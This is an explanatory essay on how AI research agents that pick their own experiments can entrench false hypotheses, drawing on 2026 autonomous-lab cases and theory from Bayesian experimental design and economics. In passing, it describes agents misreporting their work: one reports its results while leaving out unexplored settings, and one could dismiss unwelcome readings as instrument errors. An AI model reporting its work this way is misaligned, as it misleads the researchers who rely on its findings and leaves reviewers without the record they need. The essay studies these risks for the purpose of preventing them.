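# Epistemic Risks When AI Research Agents Choose Their Own Data

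## How a research agent chooses its own data

A research agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps of an investigation, including which data to collect. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if it, rather than a human, chooses the next action within at least one stage of the research. In 2026 such agents choose chemical mixtures to test, samples to put through an instrument and positions to scan with an X-ray beam. Like scientists, they often use their current hypothesis to decide what to measure. This wastes few measurements when the hypothesis is good, but an agent with a bad hypothesis may keep taking measurements that don't reveal its mistake.

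### A loop with one setting and one output

Suppose an agent studies how an output y depends on a setting x that runs from 0 to 10. Here y might be the yield of a reaction and x the amount of one ingredient. The agent starts with three measurements: 51 at x = 0, 59 at x = 2 and 56 at x = 5. Its hypothesis is that y follows a parabola with a single peak, and exactly one parabola passes through those points:

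y = 60 − (x − 3)²

The curve peaks at x = 3, with a predicted y of 60. The agent measures there and gets 60. Refitting does not change the curve. The agent then tries 2.8 and 3.2, which both come out just under 60, as predicted. After three correct predictions, the agent stops and reports that the best setting is 3.

Now suppose that the true curve follows the parabola only up to x = 6 and then climbs to a second peak of 80 at x = 8. The agent's curve predicts 35 there. Nothing in its data contradicts that prediction, and its way of choosing will never lead it to collect data there.

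A cycle of this kind, in which each result feeds the choice of the next experiment without a person deciding in between, is a closed loop. The agent's acquisition rule, the rule by which it picks its next observation, was to measure close to the top of the fitted curve. Such a rule can be an explicit formula, or it can be implicit in whatever a language model answers when a program asks it for the next experiment. The candidate pool is the set of experiments from which the agent could have chosen, here every setting from 0 to 10. The agent also had a misspecified model, meaning a set of hypotheses that does not include the truth: no parabola has two peaks. More data could not have made the model right, but a single measurement at x = 8 would have exposed it. That measurement would have been a disconfirming test, one whose result should be negative if the current hypothesis is true. (Does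 any setting above 6 beat 60? The parabola implies that none does.)

Two older fields study loops like this. In active learning, a machine learning model selects its own training examples. An adaptive design, a term from statistics and especially clinical trials, is a study plan in which earlier results change later data collection under a stated rule. A statistician who has the rule in writing can work out how it affects the estimates, but when a language model chooses data by its own reasoning, there may be no written rule to analyse.

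The target distribution is the range of cases, with their frequencies, that the conclusion should cover. *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, an early and widely used treatment, defines a learner's expected error as an average over the input distribution P(x), so that common inputs count for more than rare ones. It warns that the data an active learner collects may follow a very different distribution. In the invented case, the average error over the agent's six measurements is zero, but the error at x = 8 is 45. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) explains that actively chosen points do not come from the population distribution, so the average loss over them is a biased estimate of the population loss, whichever model is being scored. This error is called active learning bias. The same paper observed that almost all work on active learning for neural networks was ignoring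 it.

### Why people hand over the choice, and what agents control in 2026

Real experiments have many settings. Twenty ingredients at five concentrations each would give about 95 trillion mixtures. A laboratory can try only a tiny fraction of these, so a person or a program has to choose which ones.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on a system that made such choices for cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins in a mixture of cell extract and chemicals without growing living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how the language model GPT-5 designed plates of reactions, robots ran them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. Over six months the system tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best recipe made a test protein for $422 a gram,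 compared with $698 for the best earlier published recipe. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues for delegation because an autonomous laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. But not all of the gain came from the model's choices. Between rounds the staff improved the cell extract and the DNA template, and before the fourth round they gave the model the paper that reported the earlier record.

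*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) describes a smaller and more closely documented case. The Toronto group let an agent run a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a sample into its components and identifies them. Chemists prepared a plate of 28 small reactions and approved the limits of the campaign. The agent chose the order of measurement, read the spectra and decided which wells to repeat. During one stretch of almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. But a researcher had told it to measure every well, so the physical run does not show what the agent would have left out.

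*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), also from November, describes a team of language-model agents that mapped nanoparticle films at a synchrotron, a large X-ray source, for more than 50 hours over three sessions. A scientist set the objectives. The agents configured the loop and helped set up the acquisition rule, the formula that chose each position to measure. An established software package fitted a statistical model and steered the beam to the next position.

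These agents control much of the measurement but have much less say over the research agenda. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) grades scientific autonomy in four levels, the highest of which is for agents that formulate and rank new scientific questions from accumulated evidence. None of the three systems does that. A system at a yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden comes closer, because it proposes biological questions as well as experiments. However, the laboratory's senior scientist, Ross King, told Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, that humans remain essential for setting research priorities. People also set the direction at Berkeley's A-Lab, which works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026) in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. In biomedicine,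 Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, considers the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis still "often anecdotal".

### Five points at which a hypothesis can enter

The choice of the next observation is the obvious place for a hypothesis to act, but it can act earlier and later too.

An agent can shape the candidate pool before it starts choosing. The invented agent might have ruled out all settings above 6 as hopeless. In the Ginkgo project, people supplied the list of reagents, and GPT-5 kept suggesting additions in its notebook entries. The staff asked it to rank its suggestions, then bought those that were commercially available and added them to the list. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not available, so they were never added. The pool therefore reflected the model's ideas about biochemistry, the staff's starting list and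 the suppliers' catalogues. This influence is easy to miss because the data contain no record of candidates left out of the pool.

An agent's proposed experiments may pass through several filters. GPT-5 designed more plates than the laboratory needed, and Smith and colleagues used three methods to select among them. In the first three rounds, a second language model graded the designs in the role of principal investigator. The next two rounds had no grading. The last round used a rubric by human experts that gave higher scores for thorough analysis and variety. Top recipes came from designs with both high and low grades, and costs also fell in the rounds without grading. These results are weak evidence about the filter's value, because the model's tools and the materials also changed between rounds.

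Someone then has to interpret the result. *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来* (张, 2026) describes a Google system that designs molecules and tests them with a liquid-handling robot. In a screen involving the protein myoglobin, the system mistook a molecule for an improvement. Control experiments showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target, so the system changed its design rule, and the next round went better. Without the controls, that round would have built on a false success. Deciding that a measurement is faulty is also an interpretation. The Toronto agent flagged two wells as failed sample transfers, and organic chemists agreed with its calls. But an agent could dismiss a reading of 80 at x = 8 as an instrument error in the same way, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, would make that more likely when the reading is unwelcome.

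The decision to stop matters because a run of correct predictions looks like a good reason to finish. The invented agent predicted correctly because it stayed close to the peak it had already found. The measurement budget that humans set also affects the search. When Liu and colleagues replayed their archived data and allowed the agent 28 measurements, enough for the whole plate, it went through the wells in sequence and reached the best one only at the 21st measurement. With tighter budgets, it typically got there at about the seventh. They ran the 28-measurement version only once, so this result needs follow-up.

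The last step is the report, where the invented agent could truthfully publish its six measurements and its curve without mentioning that it took no measurements above x = 5. Ding and colleagues point out that a claim in computational research may also rest on one result picked afterwards from many attempts. Of the 24 runnable systems in their survey, 83% had publicly released code, but only 38% had publicly released the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. For most of these systems, readers have little way of seeing the attempts omitted from a report.

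### Finding the best item and learning the relationship

How much an agent's choice of data matters depends on what the data are for. In the Toronto replay, reliably finding the best well took fewer measurements than ranking all six oxidant systems on the plate. A simulator returned the stored measurement for each well only after the agent had selected that well. The agent found the best of the 28 wells in every campaign with a budget of eight or more. A random choice of eight wells would include it with probability 8/28, or 29%, and in a random ordering its average position would be (28 + 1)/2 = 14.5. The agent ranked all six oxidant systems in every campaign only once the budget reached 12.

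An agent searching for the best item should collect lopsided data, since nobody needs a precise yield for a poor mixture. Anyone who doubts the winner can measure it again. The claim that nothing better exists is less certain, because it depends on candidates the agent never tried. Lopsided data is a bigger problem for an agent trying to learn a relationship, because it can bias any estimate of a slope, an average or the effect of an ingredient.

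The Ginkgo paper contains claims of both kinds. The staff retested top recipes in larger formats, and the $422 figure comes from four replicates of one recipe in small tubes. GPT-5 also drew general lessons from the reactions it had designed. For example, last-round mixtures with the additive spermidine had a median protein yield of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 for those without. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures received spermidine, and may have added it to recipes that were better for other reasons. Smith and colleagues call these lessons plausible but say they require further experimental validation. One way to test the effect of spermidine would be to add it to a random half of otherwise identical mixtures.

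The team at the synchrotron used different acquisition rules for different purposes. They used an upper confidence bound to find the spot with the strongest signal. It scores each position x by μ(x) + κσ(x), the predicted value plus κ times the model's uncertainty. A small κ keeps the beam near known peaks, and a large one sends it to poorly known places. To locate the edge of a region, they used a rule that favours uncertain positions where the predicted map changes most steeply. Data gathered under the first rule would probably map the edge poorly, even if each point was accurate.

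### An agent that stays wrong, and a record that misleads

The invented agent holds what economists call a self-confirming belief, a false belief that survives because the actions based on it never produce evidence against it. The belief first harms the agent's own conclusion and anyone who acts on that conclusion.

A second harm is to the scientific record, the published papers, datasets and databases that later researchers and agents rely on. All six of the agent's measurements are accurate, but someone who downloads them and fits a curve will still expect 35 at x = 8. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022), which is about deciding when to inspect engineering structures, describes how a learner requests labels in the regions its query rule favors, so that the resulting dataset drifts away from the distribution that generated the cases. The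 paper finds the problem worse for learners that choose by what is at stake in a decision than for traditional active learners.

Either harm can occur without the other. If the second peak had reached only 50, the agent would have been right that 3 is the best setting, but its dataset would still have misled anyone interested in x = 8. An agent can also be quite wrong but do little damage to the record if it publishes its candidate pool and acquisition rule with the data, so that readers can see that it collected no data above 5.

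### What to compare an agent with

Human researchers also use their hypotheses to choose data, and they have limited budgets and favourite ideas. Showing that an agent's choices lean towards its hypothesis is therefore weak grounds for criticism by itself. An observer who measured everything would do better, but no laboratory can do that. The useful comparisons are with the data people would have chosen and with a random selection.

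Some early evidence on how agents' choices compare with those of human experts comes from a company, Gamow Labs. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of biology laboratories, gave agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them to commit to a next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. Those criteria come from what the laboratory actually decided, so the score measures agreement with experts, and an agent that picked a better experiment than the humans did would lose marks for it. Each agent ran each task only once.

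Random choice gives every member of the candidate pool some chance of selection, a condition statisticians call overlap, and no hypothesis can influence it. It is also wasteful, and it is not hard to beat on a plate with an obvious structure. Liu and colleagues concede that, in their own experiment, a fixed schedule or a standard optimisation algorithm could also have exploited the layout of the wells. For a fair test, they propose giving random, fixed, greedy and Bayesian selection the same information and budget as the agent, and scoring finding the best well separately from recovering the full ranking.

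## Theory: how informative experiments can mislead a wrong model

The parabola agent measured wherever it expected a high result, so it missed a second peak. Bayesian adaptive experimental design instead chooses the experiment from which an agent expects to learn the most. This can also mislead the agent, because it uses its own model to calculate how much it will learn. If the model is wrong, the experiments it picks can leave it with a worse conclusion than random ones would.

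### How the method chooses an experiment

The agent starts with a model that contains an unknown quantity θ, such as the slope of a line. The model gives p(y | x, θ), the probability of result y at setting x if θ has a particular value. A prior, p(θ), states how plausible the agent finds each value before it has any data. The agent then scores every candidate experiment by its expected information gain, which Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, write in this form:

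EIG(x) = E[ log p(y | x, θ) − log p(y | x) ]

E averages over values of θ drawn from the agent's current beliefs, and over the results the model predicts for each value. The term p(y | x) is the agent's prediction when it does not know θ. An experiment scores high if the plausible values of θ predict clearly different results, and zero if they all predict the same results. The score also equals the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about θ, measured as entropy.

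The agent runs the experiment with the highest score, then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each θ by p(y | x, θ) and rescaling. These new beliefs, the posterior, become the prior for the next round.

The score does not account for the target distribution, so the agent may use its whole budget on settings that rarely occur. It also measures only uncertainty about θ within the model, so it does not reward finding out that the model itself is wrong.

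### Why selection does no harm when the model is right

With a correct model, the agent can ignore the fact that it selected its own data. The probability of everything it recorded is a product over the rounds t:

p(all data | θ) = ∏ p(xₜ | earlier data) × p(yₜ | xₜ, θ)

The acquisition rule, p(xₜ | earlier data), does not depend on θ because the agent chose each setting from earlier data alone. It therefore multiplies the likelihood of every value of θ by the same number and cancels when the agent normalizes the posterior. Two agents with the same prior, model and measurements will reach the same posterior, even if one picked its settings by formula and the other at random. The argument fails if the agent drops disappointing results before it updates, or if someone influences the choice of settings using information missing from the record.

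This shows that selection does not distort the update, but the agent also has to make measurements that lead it to the truth. Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, proved that an agent maximising information will make such measurements if three main conditions hold, along with some more technical ones. The model class must contain the truth, the prior must give some probability to the truth's neighbourhood, and for every wrong value of θ, some available experiment must be able to tell it from the right one. Without such conditions, beliefs may never converge. He also proved that in the long run the strategy is at least as efficient as random sampling, and usually more efficient.

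The gain can be large. Suppose y = βx² plus noise, with β unknown and x between 0 and 1. The information about β in one measurement is proportional to x⁴, which averages 1/5 when x is chosen uniformly at random and equals 1 at x = 1. An agent that always measures at x = 1 therefore needs a fifth as many measurements as one that samples at random to estimate β with the same precision.

David MacKay gave an early account of these methods in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992). He set aside the worry about selective sampling, arguing that only the likelihood matters. But he also wrote that his criteria depend on a correct hypothesis space, and that this might be their main weakness.

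### A straight line fitted to a curve

Let the truth be y = x², with x uniform on [0, 1] in the target distribution, and let the agent fit y = βx. No value of β is right, so the model is misspecified. With representative data the best fit is

β = E[x³] / E[x²] = (1/4) / (1/3) = 0.75

and the mean squared error over the target distribution is 0.0125.

Now let the agent choose. If its current uncertainty about β has standard deviation s, and the measurement noise has standard deviation σ, then

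EIG(x) = ½ log(1 + s²x²/σ²)

This rises with x for any value of s, so the agent measures at x = 1 in every round. That choice is sensible for someone who knows that the line is straight, because a difference in slope shows most clearly at the far end. The results average 1, so the estimate of β settles at 1. The mean squared error is then 0.0333, more than two and a half times the error with representative data.

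More data make the agent more certain. If σ is 0.1, the standard deviation of β is about 0.010 after 100 measurements chosen by the agent, compared with 0.017 after 100 random measurements. The better value of 0.75 is then 25 standard deviations from the agent's estimate. The residuals also look fine, because the line meets the true curve at x = 1 and only noise remains there. A few random checks would expose the misfit, since at x = 0.5 the line predicts 0.5 and the true value is 0.25. But the acquisition rule always scores x = 0.5 below x = 1.

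An agent with the model y = βx² would make the same measurements, also conclude that β = 1, and be right everywhere. So the lopsided data do harm only when someone uses them to fit a wrong model and then applies it to settings the agent never tried. Even the straight line would predict well if the target distribution contained only settings close to 1.

Rainforth and colleagues describe the same behaviour in linear regression generally, where the expected information gain about the coefficients is always highest at the extremes of the inputs, whatever the prior. They also consider later analyses by other people. In principle, a later Bayesian analysis is safe if its own model is correct, even if the model used to collect the data was wrong. But the data may not identify every parameter in the later model. Someone who fitted y = βxᵞ to the agent's measurements would learn β but nothing about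 the exponent γ, since 1 to any power is 1.

### Simulations of active learning bias

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied this problem systematically. They compare the model an agent ends up with after choosing its own data with the best-fitting model in the same class, and score both on the target distribution. Active learning bias occurs when the agent's model has the higher expected loss. Since any finite sample leaves some error, they are interested in what remains as the data grow. They measure the bias as the proportional excess:

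bias = (loss of the actively trained model / loss of the best-fitting model) − 1

On squared error, the straight-line agent would score 0.0333/0.0125 − 1, or about 1.7. Sloman and colleagues use a different loss, the negative log likelihood, which also penalises overconfidence.

In their main simulations, the data came from a quadratic with noise, and x was uniform between 0 and 100. They fitted a straight line (too few parameters), a quadratic (the right number) and a cubic (one too many), and ran 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 measurements each. With the quadratic and the cubic, adaptive selection reduced the loss faster than random sampling, but both methods ended at the same level. With the straight line, adaptive selection ended worse than random sampling.

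The cubic result is encouraging because it suggests that a spare parameter can protect against a wrong model with fairly little downside. In the worked example, if the agent fits y = βx + γx² instead, it can no longer learn both parameters by measuring only at x = 1. The same information-seeking rule would in the long run split its measurements equally between x = 0.5 and x = 1, and the agent would find the true curve. The extra parameter helps only if it covers the way the simpler model is wrong.

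#### The harm needs no feedback

One might expect the damage to come from a vicious circle, in which a wrong belief leads to bad data and bad data strengthen the belief. In the linear case there is no such circle. After n measurements the agent's uncertainty about β is given by

1/sₙ² = 1/s₀² + Σx²/σ²

which contains the settings but none of the results. As Sloman and colleagues point out, the agent could write down its whole list of experiments before running any of them. A fixed plan optimised for the wrong model would do the same damage, and statisticians have known this about fixed plans since the 1950s. Taking the feedback out of a closed loop is therefore no cure by itself.

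Sloman and colleagues also found that active learning bias increased with misspecification across their simulations. They measured misspecification as the average divergence between the true distribution of results and that of the best-fitting model. The likelier reason for the pattern is that a worse model extrapolates worse from any unrepresentative sample, since they saw the same pattern when they restricted the range of x in other ways. They had expected it because they thought a more mistaken agent would be more mistaken about where to look, but in the linear simulations the truth had no influence on where the agent looked.

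#### Assuming more noise

When Sloman and colleagues set the model's assumed noise to a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of the true 100, the bias disappeared. This could have happened because the agent chose better experiments or because the model's wider predictions led to weaker conclusions from the data. To find out, they gave the high-noise model the experiments that had been chosen using the low-noise model. The improvement was almost the same, so nearly all of it came from the wider predictions.

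That limits what the remedy can do. However much noise the agent in the worked example assumed, it would still measure at x = 1 and still approach β = 1. Its forecasts would be less overconfident, which would improve its log likelihood, but the long-run squared error would stay at 0.0333. An agent that assumes ten times as much noise also needs about a hundred times as many measurements to reach the same certainty.

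#### Learning what people prefer

The linear case is unusual in that the results do not affect the choice of experiments. Sloman and colleagues also simulated an experiment where the results do affect that choice. In each question, the agent asked a simulated person to choose between no change and a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, which it selected from a set of 200. The agent assumed that the person followed expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. When the person did follow that theory, the agent found the right preferences faster with adaptive questions than with random ones.

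They then simulated people who followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Adaptive questions now led to systematically worse predictions than random ones. As in the regressions, more misspecification went with more bias, though the relationship was weaker, and assuming noisier choices reduced the bias. Psychologists use methods like this to estimate traits such as appetite for risk, so the bias could affect conclusions about real people. All of this evidence comes from simulations, and Sloman and colleagues leave it to future work to develop a general theory of when the bias appears.

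### Reweighting the data

An obvious repair is to count over-selected points for less. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth worked out how to do this in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. Suppose an agent will measure M items from a pool of N, and that it chose its m-th item with probability q. Their preferred estimator multiplies the loss on that item by

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1 )

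If the agent chooses uniformly at random, every weight is 1. If it plans to measure 10 of 100 items, a first item that it had a 50% chance of choosing gets a weight of about 0.11, and one with a 0.1% chance gets about 9.2. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of a fixed model's loss over the target distribution.

The correction requires overlap in every round, a record of the selection probabilities, and a pool that represents the target distribution. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring experiment fails the overlap condition, and no weighting can correct a dataset that lies entirely at x = 1. The usual fix is to add some randomness to the selection rule. Suppose the straight-line agent measured at x = 1 nine times out of ten and otherwise drew x at random. An unweighted fit would give β ≈ 0.99. A weighted fit would return to about 0.75, but nearly all of the weight would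 fall on the random tenth of the data, so most of the agent's measurements would add little to the estimate.

The weights brought linear regression models close to the best possible loss with few data points, but Farquhar and colleagues found that they made no difference to neural networks or slightly harmed them. They suggest that two errors were cancelling out. An active learner picks difficult examples, which makes its loss look too high, while a flexible model overfits its training data, which makes the loss look too low. On this account, the bias from picking difficult examples acts as a crude guard against overfitting, so removing it can make the model worse.

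*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) tested that explanation on a type of neural network that overfits less. If it were right, the corrective weights should have improved these networks' predictions. The weights removed the bias from the loss estimate but left the predictions about as good as before. Murray and colleagues suggest instead that uneven weights add variance, which offsets the benefit of the correction. Neither explanation is settled. The case for using the weights is much stronger for evaluating a finished model, because overfitting to the training data is no longer an issue.

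### Choosing more robust experiments

Other remedies change which experiments the agent runs. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, begin by splitting the error into parts. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best model in the agent's class, and f̂ the model it has learned. Averaged over the target distribution,

E[(f̂ − f*)²] = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

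The misspecification error, E[(f̄ − f*)²], is fixed once the agent has chosen its class of models, while the estimation error, E[(f̂ − f̄)²], depends on the data. The last term is positive if the differences f̄ − f* and f̂ − f̄ tend to have the same sign, which Tang and colleagues call error amplification, and negative if they tend to offset each other.

In the worked example, f̄ = 0.75x and f̂ = x. The misspecification error is 0.0125, the estimation error is 0.0208, and the last term is exactly zero, as it always is for linear regression. The three terms add up to the 0.0333 found earlier. In nonlinear models the last term can matter, and an agent could in principle choose data that make it negative.

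Tang and colleagues propose two acquisition rules. One multiplies the expected information gain by a factor that falls as the agent's settings drift away from the target distribution. After repeated measurements at x = 1, this would push the straight-line agent towards lower settings. The other adds a factor that favours settings where the learned model disagrees with a stand-in for the best model in the class.

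Both rules were tested with misspecified models on a quadratic curve, on locating sources from the strength of their signals, and on choosing when to take blood samples after a drug dose. The rule with all three factors had the lowest error in each test, ahead of random choice and the standard method. In the signal and blood-sample tests it also chose the least representative data, which suggests that representativeness is only part of what protects an agent. The quadratic result is harder to interpret because the agent was fitting a linear model, so the amplification term should have been zero and the improvement must have come from a smaller estimation error.

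These rules assume that the target distribution is known. That assumption is easy to meet when the agent is working through a fixed plate of samples, since it needs only their settings and not their results, but hard to meet when nobody knows which cases will matter. The rule with all three factors also needs a good stand-in for the best model, which the agent has to train on the same data. Both rules have tuning parameters, and Tang and colleagues say there is still no principled way to set them automatically. An agent that doesn't know the truth cannot easily check whether it has set them well.

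*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a game and needs no target distribution. The agent picks an experiment, then an imaginary opponent, "nature", changes the true process to make that experiment as uninformative as possible. Nature can move the process only a limited distance from the agent's model. The agent picks the experiment with the largest information gain in the worst case, hence "maximin".

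The solution replaces expected information gain with a related quantity that depends on a number α between 0 and 1. The method approaches the standard one as α approaches 1, and the value it assigns to every experiment falls to zero as α approaches 0. The agent also updates by multiplying its prior by p(y | x, θ)ᵅ, so each result changes its beliefs less.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested this on a linear regression whose real noise had heavier tails than the model assumed, and on a comparison of two success rates whose counts varied more than the model allowed. Lower values of α gave better calibrated credible intervals in both. In the regression, the typical error of the estimates under the optimal design fell only from 0.257 to 0.247. Random designs had errors of 0.462 or more. In the comparison of rates, the best value of α cut the error from 0.106 to 0.071.

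In both tests, though, the model was right about the average result and wrong only about the scatter around it. The straight-line agent has the opposite problem, because its model gets the average wrong. For that model, the robust score is ½ log(1 + αs²x²/σ²), which is the ordinary score with the noise variance increased from σ² to σ²/α. This score is still highest at x = 1 for every α above zero, so the agent would keep measuring there, although it would be less sure that β is 1.

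The method assumes that the truth lies within nature's budget, and someone has to choose α before seeing any data. Abdulsamad and colleagues call that choice subjective, much like the choice of a prior. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025), by Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, takes a related approach and replaces the likelihood with a loss function that the user selects. In its experiments, this approach performed about as well as the standard method when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong. However, the user has to know which loss will be robust to an error that nobody has yet identified.

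## Theory: when self-chosen evidence keeps a false belief in place

The straight-line agent could have planned all of its measurements in advance. Most agents choose as they go, so their beliefs affect what they observe, and their observations affect their beliefs. Economists have studied this situation since the 1970s, usually with a seller who sets a price, sees how much people buy, and sets the next price. They ask whether such an agent eventually learns the truth and, if not, which errors can last.

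### Learners whose hypotheses include the truth

Suppose the agent that found a peak of 60 at x = 3 also considers the true hypothesis, which has a second peak of 80 at x = 8. It gives this hypothesis a probability of 10% and the parabola 90%. The parabola predicts 35 at x = 8, so the agent expects 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 80 = 39.5 there. If it wants the highest y in each round, it will keep measuring at x = 3, where both hypotheses predict 60, so the 10% will never change.

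An agent that looks further ahead may decide differently. Measuring at x = 8 lowers its expected result in the current round by 20.5. But there is a 10% chance of finding a setting that is better by 20, which adds an expected 2 to every later round. If noise is negligible, the expected gain outweighs the loss when at least 11 more rounds follow.

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes a seller who can get stuck in this way. She knows that the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give 50% at a price of 1, so she learns nothing from sales at that price about which formula is true. If she gives the second formula a probability of two thirds and cares only about the next customer, she will charge exactly 1. She will then keep charging 1 and earn an average of 0.50 per customer. If she knew which formula was true,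 she would earn about 0.54 under the first or 0.53 under the second. The paper shows that a short-sighted seller who starts at a different price can also drift to 1. In this example, a seller can learn the true formula exponentially fast by avoiding prices where the two predictions nearly coincide.

Planning ahead does not always prevent the problem. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) showed that a seller choosing from a finite set of prices may never fully learn the demand, even if she follows the best possible plan. *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* (McLennan, 1984) showed the same for a continuous range of prices. In both models, the seller values future profits less than present ones, so another experiment may eventually stop seeming worth its cost.

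*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines the corresponding situation in games. Each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. Their beliefs about what would follow a move that nobody makes can be false, and they stay false because no player ever sees evidence against them. The agent stuck at x = 3 is a one-player version. It is right about x = 3 but wrong about x = 8, which it never tests.

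These traps are unlikely when an agent gives up little by experimenting. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) summarises the earlier literature as showing that an agent that is patient enough, or gives up little enough by experimenting, will with high probability learn enough to choose the action that is best under full information. It may not learn things that don't affect that choice. This is encouraging for research agents because, while a seller who tries a bad price loses sales, an agent that only has to report the best setting at the end loses one measurement when it tries a bad one.

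### Berk's theorem: wrong hypotheses and passive data

That result requires the agent's hypotheses to include the truth. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) covers the case where they don't and the agent has no influence on the data. The agent's beliefs end up confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth, meaning those with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average of log(p/q) over results as they really occur, where p is the true probability of a result and q is its probability under the hypothesis. It is zero for a perfect hypothesis and positive for any other.

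Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives an example in which a signal takes the value "a" two thirds of the time, but the agent considers only two possibilities, four fifths and one half. The agent eventually becomes certain of four fifths because it diverges less from the truth (0.021 versus 0.025, with base-10 logarithms). Because the two divergences are so close, this can take tens of thousands of observations. Berk showed that if several hypotheses tie for closest to the truth, beliefs may never settle on one of them.

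An agent with passive data therefore ends up with roughly the best approximation to a fixed source that its hypotheses allow.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium: the best fit depends on behaviour

Once the agent's actions determine its data, no hypothesis need be the best fit overall. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend Berk's idea to this case. Let w(x) be the share of the time that the agent takes action x, q(y | x) the true probability of result y after that action, and p(y | x, θ) its probability under hypothesis θ. For a single agent without private signals, the misfit of θ is

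K(w, θ) = Σₓ w(x) E[ log( q(y | x) / p(y | x, θ) ) ]

where E averages over the true results at x. The agent is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium if its behaviour w is optimal under some belief that puts all its weight on the hypotheses with the lowest K(w, θ). In other words, the agent acts on its best-fitting hypotheses, and those hypotheses fit best given how it acts.

The measure of fit depends on the behaviour w, which is why the straight-line agent's best slope was 0.75 on representative data and 1 on its own data. An action that the agent never takes has w(x) = 0, so a hypothesis can be very wrong about that action without fitting any worse. As Esponda and Pouzo note, only the set of hypotheses limits what the agent can believe about such actions.

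Sampling every action doesn't guarantee correct beliefs either. In one of their examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10, and true average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. She believes sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. These ranges exclude the line through both true points, which has a = 42 and b = 4. If she always charges 2, her best-fitting line predicts revenue of 100 at the high price, versus 68 at the low one, so she wants to switch. If she always charges 10, every best-fitting line predicts revenue of at least 53.6 at the low price, versus 20 at the high one, so she wants to switch back.

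In the only equilibrium, she mixes the two prices, charging 2 in 35 periods out of 36. Her best-fitting line then has a = 40 and b = 10/3, and both prices appear to bring in about 67. In fact, the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. She keeps sampling the high price indefinitely but still overestimates its sales by a factor of more than three.

### A seller with two wrong hypotheses

An equilibrium describes where an agent could settle, but not whether it will. Fudenberg and colleagues fully work out when it will for an agent with exactly two hypotheses, both of which may be wrong. In their main example, a seller chooses a price a, labelled −1, 0 or 1. Under hypothesis H, the average payoff is −a(a − 2), and the high price is best. Under hypothesis L, it is −a(a + 2), and the low price is best. The true average is −a² − 0.3.

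| Price a | Payoff under H | Payoff under L | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

When the seller is nearly sure of H, she charges the high price and expects about 1, but gets −1.3 on average. This is 2.3 away from H's prediction but only 1.7 from L's, so the results shift her belief towards L. When she is nearly sure of L, she charges the low price, and by the same arithmetic the results shift her belief towards H.

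What happens next depends on her patience. She discounts future payoffs at a rate r, and her results are noisy, with standard deviation σ. The critical rate is

r̂ = 6/σ²

The threshold is 6 when σ = 1 and falls to 1.5 when σ = 2, because noisier results take longer to bring a benefit and only a more patient seller will wait for it.

An impatient seller, with r above r̂, ends up charging the middle price forever. If she is completely short-sighted, she chooses it whenever she gives H a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. At that price both hypotheses predict the same results, so her belief stops changing and she never decides between H and L. Fudenberg and colleagues state that her belief converges to 1/2, but their own account of how beliefs move implies that it stops at the edge of the range in which she prefers the middle price, or stays at its starting value if it began inside that range.

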